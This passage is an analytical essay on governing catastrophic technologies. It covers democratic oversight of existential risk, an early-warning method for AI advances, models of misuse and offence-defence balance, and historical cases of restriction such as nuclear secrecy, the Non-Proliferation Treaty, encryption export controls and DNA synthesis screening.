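The engineers who objected to Maven were unelected experts. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the public should also have a say, including over which dangers matter. Both worked in the field they criticise, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge.

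Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. It combines three beliefs: that humans should explore ways of becoming something more than human, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future can matter more than anything happening now. Cremer and Kemp say these beliefs shape what the field counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach an advanced stage of technology. A billion years of peaceful, fair and sustainable life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

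Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree with this view of well-being. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes it. The field is also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and gets much of its money from a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral theory may be true, but they argue that because nobody knows which theory is true, it is risky to let one small group decide which dangers the rest of humanity should accept. For example, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone else sees it as protection.

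They also accuse the field of endorsing dangerous remedies. They object most strongly to Bostrom's surveillance system, which an authoritarian government could take over, and to an earlier paper in which he defended pre-emptive action against countries that develop an extinction-level technology. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments use a threat to grab emergency powers, and cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more of these powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

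The charge is partly unfair to Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", but he presents them as a possible necessity and leaves open whether they would be desirable overall. They reply that he published the argument in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and then promoted it in a TED Talk and a podcast. Their concern is reasonable, since a government looking for an excuse to adopt such measures could ignore his caveats.

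Their own preference is in some ways more restrictive than Bostrom's. He wants to slow some technologies and speed up others, but they doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which ones will be dangerous. They ask why outright bans and moratoriums would be any harder than that. They cite a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. But that treaty restrains states and offers little guidance on how to stop an individual who ignores a ban.

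To put the public in charge, supporters of broad oversight propose surveys, a more varied research field and assemblies in which citizens hear evidence and debate before voting. Policies to reduce existential risk would have to go through these assemblies and win approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens. This would be slow, which is a serious drawback if a technology that could destroy civilization appears suddenly.

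### Early warnings for public debate

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest identifying "canaries", advances in AI that signal a larger change is coming, so that the public can debate the change before there is an emergency.

Experts map the milestones on the way to an important event, drawing an arrow from each milestone to those it would help unlock. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with any bottleneck that blocks the route to something important. When researchers reach a canary, the organisers can convene a citizens' jury or a similar process, with particular attention to the people the technology would affect most.

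Cremer and Whittlestone give election manipulation as one example. They would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. One plausible answer in 2021 was that voters stopped chatting once they realised they were talking to a bot. Specialists in language and machine learning would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing. Language models have since largely removed that obstacle, so such a warning would have been useful only if the debate had started quickly.

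In this scheme, experts choose the warning signs and citizens discuss what to do about them, which is a narrower role for the public than "democratic" suggests. Cremer and Whittlestone leave it to future work to let citizens name the events they fear. They also admit that a good map of milestones might help developers reach the dangerous ones sooner. They had not tried the full method when they proposed it. For their second illustration, a map of the route to human-level AI, they used interviews with 25 experts but drew the connections themselves.

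### Three claims that need different evidence

Supporters of distributed oversight tend to claim that many overseers notice more hazards, make more legitimate decisions, and are harder to capture. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

Broad oversight can be more accurate at **noticing hazards**. If each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a particular danger, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent reviewers will spot it. If all ten had the same training and blind spot, the figure would stay close to 20 per cent. Cremer and Kemp rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematics and computer simulations to argue that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group of individually better ones. Real evidence would be a record of hazards that outsiders caught after insiders had missed them.

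Extra reviewers also create extra risk if the thing they are reviewing is a dangerous method, since any of them could leak it.

Legitimacy depends on whether the people who bear a risk had a real say in accepting it. How an assembly chose its members and whether the government followed its advice are better evidence of this than accident statistics, which cannot settle the question. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a government may instead use the public to approve a technology it has already decided on. Activism by experts also does poorly on this test, since Google's protesters had no more of a public mandate than its managers.

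A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. Cremer and Kemp note the common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They take this caution as a sign that the public does care about catastrophic risk, but it could equally show that public control sometimes gives up large benefits.

Overseers' resistance to capture depends more on who controls their funding and careers than on how many overseers there are. Fifty university departments with the same sponsor may behave much like one. Sundaram notes that critics have accused several British professional bodies of hiding the extent of their financial ties to the arms and fossil fuel industries. The best evidence would come from cases where overseers had to choose between their duty and their sponsor, as Google's employees did over Maven.

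Cremer and Kemp add that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, which suggests that voters restrain their leaders. But their account of nuclear weapons is evidence against this, because the United States was a democracy when it gave one person the power to launch a nuclear attack and built an enormous system of military secrecy.

### People who ignore the norms

The main objection is that a code of ethics will not deter someone who wants to kill millions of people. Norms can restrain a careless scientist, or a well-meaning one who is too optimistic about a risky project. They are also suited to Bostrom's hidden hazards, where nobody means any harm. But members of his apocalyptic residual would hardly care about losing their colleagues' respect.

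The best reply is that someone who ignores norms usually needs help from people who follow them. A would-be bioterrorist may have to learn techniques from a teacher, find a laboratory to work in, buy materials and read published methods. At each step, someone could notice something odd, ask a question or refuse to help. Sundaram's community laboratories do this when they screen applicants and forbid solitary work. DNA suppliers do it when they check their customers, although Sundaram does not discuss them.

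Oversight by many hands still involves restricting access, as when a supplier turns a customer away or a journal withholds a method. But instead of a central authority, many people in separate organisations make these decisions, and each has some ability to notice what the others missed.

Oversight by many hands also works only while the attacker depends on somebody. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, nobody needs a supplier or a laboratory. Once a method or a model's weights are public, a journal or company achieves little by refusing to publish them again. Even where attackers need a supplier, they need only one, so a single careless company can undo the caution of all the others.

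The reply is weaker still when a government wants the weapon. Sundaram herself asks what room distributed governance would have under a regime that demands a particular technological direction. Such a government can train the scientists, supply the materials and keep the results secret. A researcher who refuses to take part may face much worse consequences than losing a grant.

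## How many people would misuse it, and can defence keep up?

The case for restriction depends heavily on how many people would use a dangerous technology to kill. The figure of 8,000 attackers under universal access is based on the assumption that all of them try and succeed. If one in ten tried and one in a hundred attempts worked, there would be eight successful attacks. These fractions are illustrative, and the historical record is at best a rough guide to the real ones.

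### Aum Shinrikyo and the shortage of cases

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls this the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme uncovered so far. He counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and release an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters of 2001. This count excludes groups such as Al-Qaeda, which sought such weapons but got less far.

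A sceptic would say the list is so short because hardly anyone wants to start a plague. A supporter of restriction would say that hardly anyone in the 1990s could have made one, so the count is weak evidence of how many people would try if it were easy.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examined the difficulties the cult ran into. It drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones partly because of the practical skill involved. A suitably trained person can follow a chemical recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

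If Danzig is right, a published biological method helps a would-be attacker less than it seems to, because carrying it out in a laboratory is a separate obstacle. Nobody knows how long that obstacle will last. Machines and commercial services can take over some laboratory steps, and researchers have begun trials to test whether AI helps novices with the rest.

Motive may also limit misuse. People who want mass death for its own sake are presumably much rarer than people who use violence for a political goal, and they may be less capable and less well connected. Governments can also bargain with people who have political goals. But Aum doesn't fit this argument well. It was an apocalyptic sect, yet it built the largest known programme, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter it.

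It already looks fairly easy to do terrible damage, and some people want to, yet no terrorist has come close to devastating civilisation. Perhaps such attacks are harder than they look, or the people who want to carry them out are less competent than feared. Either explanation would weaken the case for new restrictions, at least for now. But existing precautions, many of which are restrictions, may also work better than people realise.

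Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if every serious biological attempt had a 30 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, there would be about an even chance that neither of the first two would cause them.

### Is individual destructive power growing?

Bostrom's argument is about the future, so a short list of past attacks cannot refute it, but a rising trend in the damage small groups can do would support it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see anyone show such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes.

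He cites Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is a good reply to the claim that mass killing is already getting steadily easier, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a black ball would be a sudden break. A chart that ended in 1944 would not have shown the atomic bomb coming. But if the absence of a trend doesn't count against Bostrom's hypothesis, it is hard to say what evidence would.

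Hanson also worries about designing rules around extreme examples, which lawyers warn against with the saying "bad cases make bad law". People can imagine unlikely disasters that only a strong government could prevent, and others that only a strong government could cause, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Hanson would rather improve governance in general, so that societies get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks. That is sensible, but a government would still have to decide what to do about a particular dangerous technology next year.

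### A model of how long civilisation lasts

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos turns the worry about access into a formula. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance C that civilisation survives for y years is:

*C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)*

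Every person has to get through every year without setting off the disaster, so the formula multiplies 1 − P by itself once for each person in each year. The median survival time, by which there is a 50 per cent chance that civilisation has ended, is approximately:

*0.7 ÷ (E × P)*

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. Twice as many people with access means half as much time.

Sotos imagines a future in which a million hospital workers around the world design custom viruses to treat patients, especially those with cancer. If each worker had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the total risk would be about one in a thousand per year, and civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years. The chance of civilisation ending in the first decade would be about 1 per cent. Sotos considers one in a billion optimistic, given human nature.

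Sotos also looked for evidence on how many people could soon have the skill. PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, listed about 1.56 million author names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year, another rate he considers, the median would be just under 40 years.

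So the answer can be 40 years or 700, depending on a value of P that nobody has measured. The number of people who have written genetics papers is also a poor guide to E. Sotos defines E as the number of people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it widely enough to end civilisation. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although weapon designs are comparatively well known. In biology, the same standard would exclude nearly everyone who has written a genetics paper, and it would have excluded Aum, even though Aum was a whole organisation.

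The model's most pessimistic assumption is that the first attack always ends civilisation, which rules out near misses that might lead governments to tighten security. If only one attack in a thousand were fatal, the 700 years would become 700,000. Sotos also assumes that people act independently, although one attack might inspire others. He holds E and P constant too, but shows that if E grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

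Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs raises the estimated chance of long-run survival. Suppose the total risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per year. Civilisation would then have about a 50 per cent chance of lasting 7,000 years. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give only 3 per cent. The model helps show which quantities matter, but it should not be read as a forecast.

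### Would fewer extremists help?

E and P have equal weight in Sotos's formula, so reducing people's willingness to attack should help as much as reducing access. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes reducing that willingness through deradicalisation. He argues that Bostrom says too little about why someone becomes part of the apocalyptic residual.

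In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death in front of her during China's Cultural Revolution. She becomes an astrophysicist at a secret military base, comes to despise humanity, and invites an alien civilisation to invade. Ćirković suspects that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant share of real would-be destroyers in a similar way. If so, governments could reduce the residual by resisting totalitarianism and drawing people back from its ideologies.

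Bostrom's remedy of heavier surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to catch if it made a country more totalitarian. Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which each increase in policing produces new extremists, who then seem to justify another increase.

Ćirković supports the idea with a novel and scholarship on totalitarianism, but gives no figures on what radicalised actual terrorists. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Ćirković accepts that the idea needs more research.

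Bostrom, however, estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. Simple arithmetic gives figures of this size. Suppose 8,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 8 to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the 8,000 to 4,000 prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 10 per cent.

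The range from 8 to 8,000 covers three factors of ten. Halving covers log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, of one factor of ten. The share of the risk removed is therefore 0.3 divided by 3, or 10 per cent. In general it is log₁₀(2)/k, where k is the number of factors of ten over which the required number might fall. With k = 6, which would fit a residual of a million people, the share is 5 per cent. Larger cuts do better:

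| Cut in the number of attackers | Risk removed if k = 3 | Risk removed if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 67 per cent | 33 per cent |

The table applies equally to restrictions on access. Halving the number of people who can use a technology halves the number of attackers, and so removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. Restriction looks better than deradicalisation only where it cuts the number of attackers much further, rather than just making access somewhat harder.

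Efforts to change or screen people's motives are worth much more when access is already so narrow that the expected number of attackers is below one. Among 100,000 licensed specialists, halving the share who would attack would cut the chance of having any attacker from about 10 per cent to about 5, which halves the risk if one attacker is enough to do the damage.

Bostrom's estimate also depends on treating each tenfold range as equally likely, which is a way of expressing ignorance. And it concerns only the devastation of civilisation. For ordinary terrorism, half as many attackers would probably mean roughly half as many deaths, which is reason enough to pursue deradicalisation.

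### When more effort favours the defender

The number of attackers matters less if defenders can stop them or limit the damage. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this balance can change as both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. In several kinds of conflict, extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

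A border wall is a simple example. Half a wall gives little protection because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length to close the gap makes it much more than twice as useful.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Attackers look for "zero days", flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. Defenders look for the same flaws in order to fix them. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is:

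*A × (N − D) ÷ N*

A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally can make a program less secure at first and more secure later. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the expected number rises to 2.5. It then falls as the defender misses fewer flaws, reaching 0.9 when each side finds nine and zero when each finds all ten.

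This pattern appears under four conditions. First, full protection at any point must stop an attack there. Second, the defender must have enough resources to fully protect every point. Third, any lower investment must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed at least partly if it gets through at any point, and fail otherwise.

Missile defence probably cannot keep up with attack. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the ship doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through.

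Software may not always pass either. In the simple model, nobody adds new flaws, but programmers write new code all the time. To win in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that companies must actually spend money on defence. If an attacker invests and the defender does not, the attacker gains the advantage, even if the defender could win in theory. A developer can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but a hospital that never installs it stays exposed.

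*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers who learn of one can repair it. An army would gain much less from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders are unlikely to teach it anything useful.

### Vaccines are slower than software patches

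Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that biology is a harder case. The defender would have to either protect against every agent that someone might release, or produce a remedy very quickly after an attack.

Sotos writes that for such a remedy to work, someone has to detect the outbreak and identify its cause. Scientists then have to develop and test a treatment or vaccine, manufacturers may have to make billions of doses, and health services have to deliver them, all before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to make the right decisions promptly, and they may not. A vaccine against one pathogen may do nothing against the next. Sotos points out that if a million different attacks were possible and each defence took a year to develop, the world could be vulnerable for a million years.

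Better technology might not be enough for defenders to keep up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of protein structure prediction, where even a very capable AI model may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defenders could also lose their lead if AI in some field approached a performance ceiling, since everyone else would eventually catch up. The outcome would then depend on whether attack or defence was easier in that field.

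The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI could increase that advantage. One study is weak evidence for such an important claim, though the slow steps in vaccine production also support it.

Some biological defences come closer to complete protection. Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, even when nobody knows which one is spreading. A country could put them in place before an attack, and a newly designed pathogen would not make them obsolete. Sotos's million years of vulnerability applies mainly to defences that have to match a particular attack.

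### Choosing which technologies come first

If some technologies help defenders and others help attackers, it makes sense to try to influence which arrive first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. The order matters even if people eventually develop everything that can be developed, because a vaccine that arrives five years before a pathogen is worth far more than one that arrives five years after it. Delaying a dangerous technology can also leave time for other protections, or for a more capable government to take office.

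Bostrom thinks some choices are easy. In his view, scientists should not work on biological weapons, or on ways for one person to alter the Earth's climate drastically, and they should think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. He also thinks funders should support better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

He admits that the strategy makes no sense if inventions are as unpredictable as balls drawn blindly from an urn. People need some clue to what they are about to draw. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures that hint at their colour. Strings might also tie some of the balls together, so that pulling out one drags out others.

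The main objection is that nobody can read those clues reliably. Medical research aims to protect people, yet Sotos argues that learning to cure genetic disease also means learning to cause it. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tools that find software vulnerabilities so that defenders can fix them may also help criminals exploit them. A funder who guessed wrong could speed up the development of a weapon or delay a cure.

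Ćirković tries to answer this objection with his other proposal. He wants researchers to map which possible technologies lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They could then look for the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to someone unfamiliar with its thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together. Forecasters already have some methods for this, including patent analysis and structured surveys of experts.

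Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by arguing that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But this example also shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about the future of his own technology, and drawing the map would require many such forecasts. Nobody has seen a finished tree of technologies the way a mechanic has seen thousands of working cars. An accurate map would also be dangerous to publish, because it would show attackers where to look.

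*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) offers policymakers a more modest standard, which is to try to move the balance towards defence. Asking which side is ahead overall may not be very useful, because "offence-defence balance" can refer to several things, including the incentive to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an operation. Judging only the effect of a particular change is easier. Whether a change helps defence is fairly clear for outbreak monitoring, but not for research on making viruses more effective as medicines.

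For many dual-use tools, whether defence can keep up depends on who gets them first. A program that finds software flaws is protective if developers can use it for several months before criminals do, but dangerous if criminals get it first. This is the reason for giving defenders early access to new AI models. A head start of a few months helps less in biology, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes.

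## When has restriction worked?

A head start for defenders is useful only if someone can keep a dangerous technology away from attackers in the meantime. Physicists and governments tried this with the atomic bomb, the US government tried it with encryption, and companies that make DNA to order are trying it now. They have had very different results.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard wanted to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret years before anyone knew how to produce one. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on interviews and the participants' letters, reports that he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to classify the patent. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unimpressed, because they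 found scientific secrecy alien and thought his reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

The question became urgent in January 1939, when news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this possibility secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down something unlikely and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

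By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and he asked *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider arrangement, in which physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

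Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join a pact to withhold results. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributes this to the publication of a single letter, but Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. His team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power if rivals published first. A news release had also led the team to believe, wrongly, that an American group had already announced the team's main finding.

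On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each uranium nucleus released between three and four neutrons when it split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since the team that insisted on publishing thought a bomb was far off.

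A second attempt in 1940 went better. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior Columbia physicist eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Secrecy left this mistake uncorrected. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can know that.

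In the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and offered to have a committee review papers on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors would still get credit. Scientists and editors ran this restriction, the first effective system of nuclear secrecy in America, without the government. The fall of France had made many of them more willing to accept it.

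Secrecy about the atomic bomb did not hold for long after World War II. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two. The secrets were mostly facts about nature, which any country with good physicists could rediscover. The destruction of Hiroshima had also shown the world that a bomb would work.

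### Why there are only nine nuclear states

The materials for a nuclear bomb were much harder to get than the knowledge. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It is chemically the same as the rest, so separating it takes a large and precise industrial plant. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a way to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project spent roughly four-fifths of its budget producing these materials and a few per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

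In the 1960s Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs still provided. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. After about three years they had produced a credible design, but they would still have needed plutonium to build it.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Bostrom counts only nine countries that have them, and says no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. He partly credits treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons from spreading.

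The scarcity of bomb materials does not by itself explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany could have built bombs decades ago, but both had American protection and strong political reasons not to. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Scarce materials made a weapons programme slow, expensive and hard to hide, which gave other governments time to dissuade a country with incentives or threats.

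### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that could supply it agreed to help. All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

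The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which work much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, attach seals and install cameras, and then check whether the books balance:

*Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships out 30 and has 108 left, then 2 kilograms are missing. The agency's benchmark for concern is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount someone might need to make a first bomb.

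The method is less reliable at very large plants. If a factory handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten times the benchmark. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and close knowledge of how the plant operates.

Undeclared material is a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. Inspectors can also take dust samples that reveal traces of undeclared work.

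Even good inspections can only alert other countries to a possible weapons programme, not stop it. In 1992 the IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but other countries failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Sharing peaceful nuclear technology can also help a country build a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

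Critics complain that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes an unequal order permanent. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a bomb before 1967. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". The number of warheads has fallen far below its Cold War peak of about 70,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. In 2017 many countries without nuclear weapons adopted a separate treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

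The complaint is fair, but countries without the bomb also have a selfish reason to stay in the older treaty, because it restrains their neighbours. Few would be safer if every country were equally free to build one. The inequality still weakens the restriction, since governments are less willing to support stricter inspections when the states demanding them keep their own arsenals.

### Encryption escaped through books and the internet

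Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, it was used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies, and US export law treated it as a munition. By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to put it in ordinary products, but the government feared that hostile states, terrorists and criminals abroad would use it to hide from American intelligence.

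Companies could usually get permission to export an encryption product if they made it weak enough. A common limit was a 40-bit key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tested a billion keys a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key, which companies could freely sell domestically, would take the same computer about 10²² years. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a strong version in the United States and a weak one abroad.

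US export controls on encryption covered software that anyone could copy for free. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and it soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The controls exempted printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

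The State Department once allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, argued in court that source code was speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996.

In January 2000 the government largely gave up restricting strong encryption. Companies could sell it to private customers in most countries after a government review, and people who published source code freely only had to notify the authorities. Browser makers could give everyone the same protection. Strong encryption now protects card payments, bank accounts, medical records and private messages from thieves and hostile governments. A committee of the US National Research Council had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

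Encryption can also stop police from reading a suspect's messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files. But the old controls would have done little about that, because they kept strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers, who used whatever came with their browser, while anyone with something serious to hide could download PGP. The weak encryption they allowed also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the export-grade encryption of the 1990s, which the attackers could then break.

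Encryption was feared but turned out to be mainly protective, because far more people needed to keep secrets from criminals than needed to hide crimes. This is a good reason to ask who would use a technology if it were freely available. The example is less relevant to pathogens, because the spread of a pathogen protects nobody.

### How DNA suppliers check orders

Laboratories routinely order DNA online by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus starting from DNA they had ordered. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that this changed the policy debate because it showed that someone could rebuild a virus without having a sample of it. Securing stored samples was no longer enough, and the companies that sold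 DNA became a point where access could be controlled.

Some of these companies began checking orders voluntarily. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter showed how patchy the checks were by using an invented company name to order a short, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA and having it delivered to a house in London. Suppliers formed associations to agree on common standards, but competition between them made this harder. In 2009 two large companies proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Critics said it would be less effective than what many suppliers already did, and the companies withdrew it within months.

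When screening an order, DNA suppliers first use software to compare it with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent international, British, American and industry rules and finds agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and look more closely at anyone who orders a sequence of concern.

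Agreeing on which sequences are concerning is harder. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* ran 1.1 million test sequences through four screening systems, which agreed on more than 80 per cent of them. That could leave up to 220,000 disagreements, but the test was harder than a normal day's orders because the researchers deliberately included many dangerous sequences and their harmless relatives. They have since written a common set of rules for deciding such cases.

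Checking customers need not be very expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for longer pieces of DNA, but says that cost remains a major barrier to wider adoption. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, wants the government to make screening compulsory (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Suppliers that screen have to delay some orders and sometimes turn customers away, and a competitor that skips screening may get the business.

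### Screening rules in late 2026

The United States has been slow to set firm rules. In 2006, an official advisory board recommended requiring federally funded scientists to use suppliers that screen. The government first required this under a framework issued in 2024, but a presidential order in 2025 called for a replacement, which the White House published on 5 November 2026.

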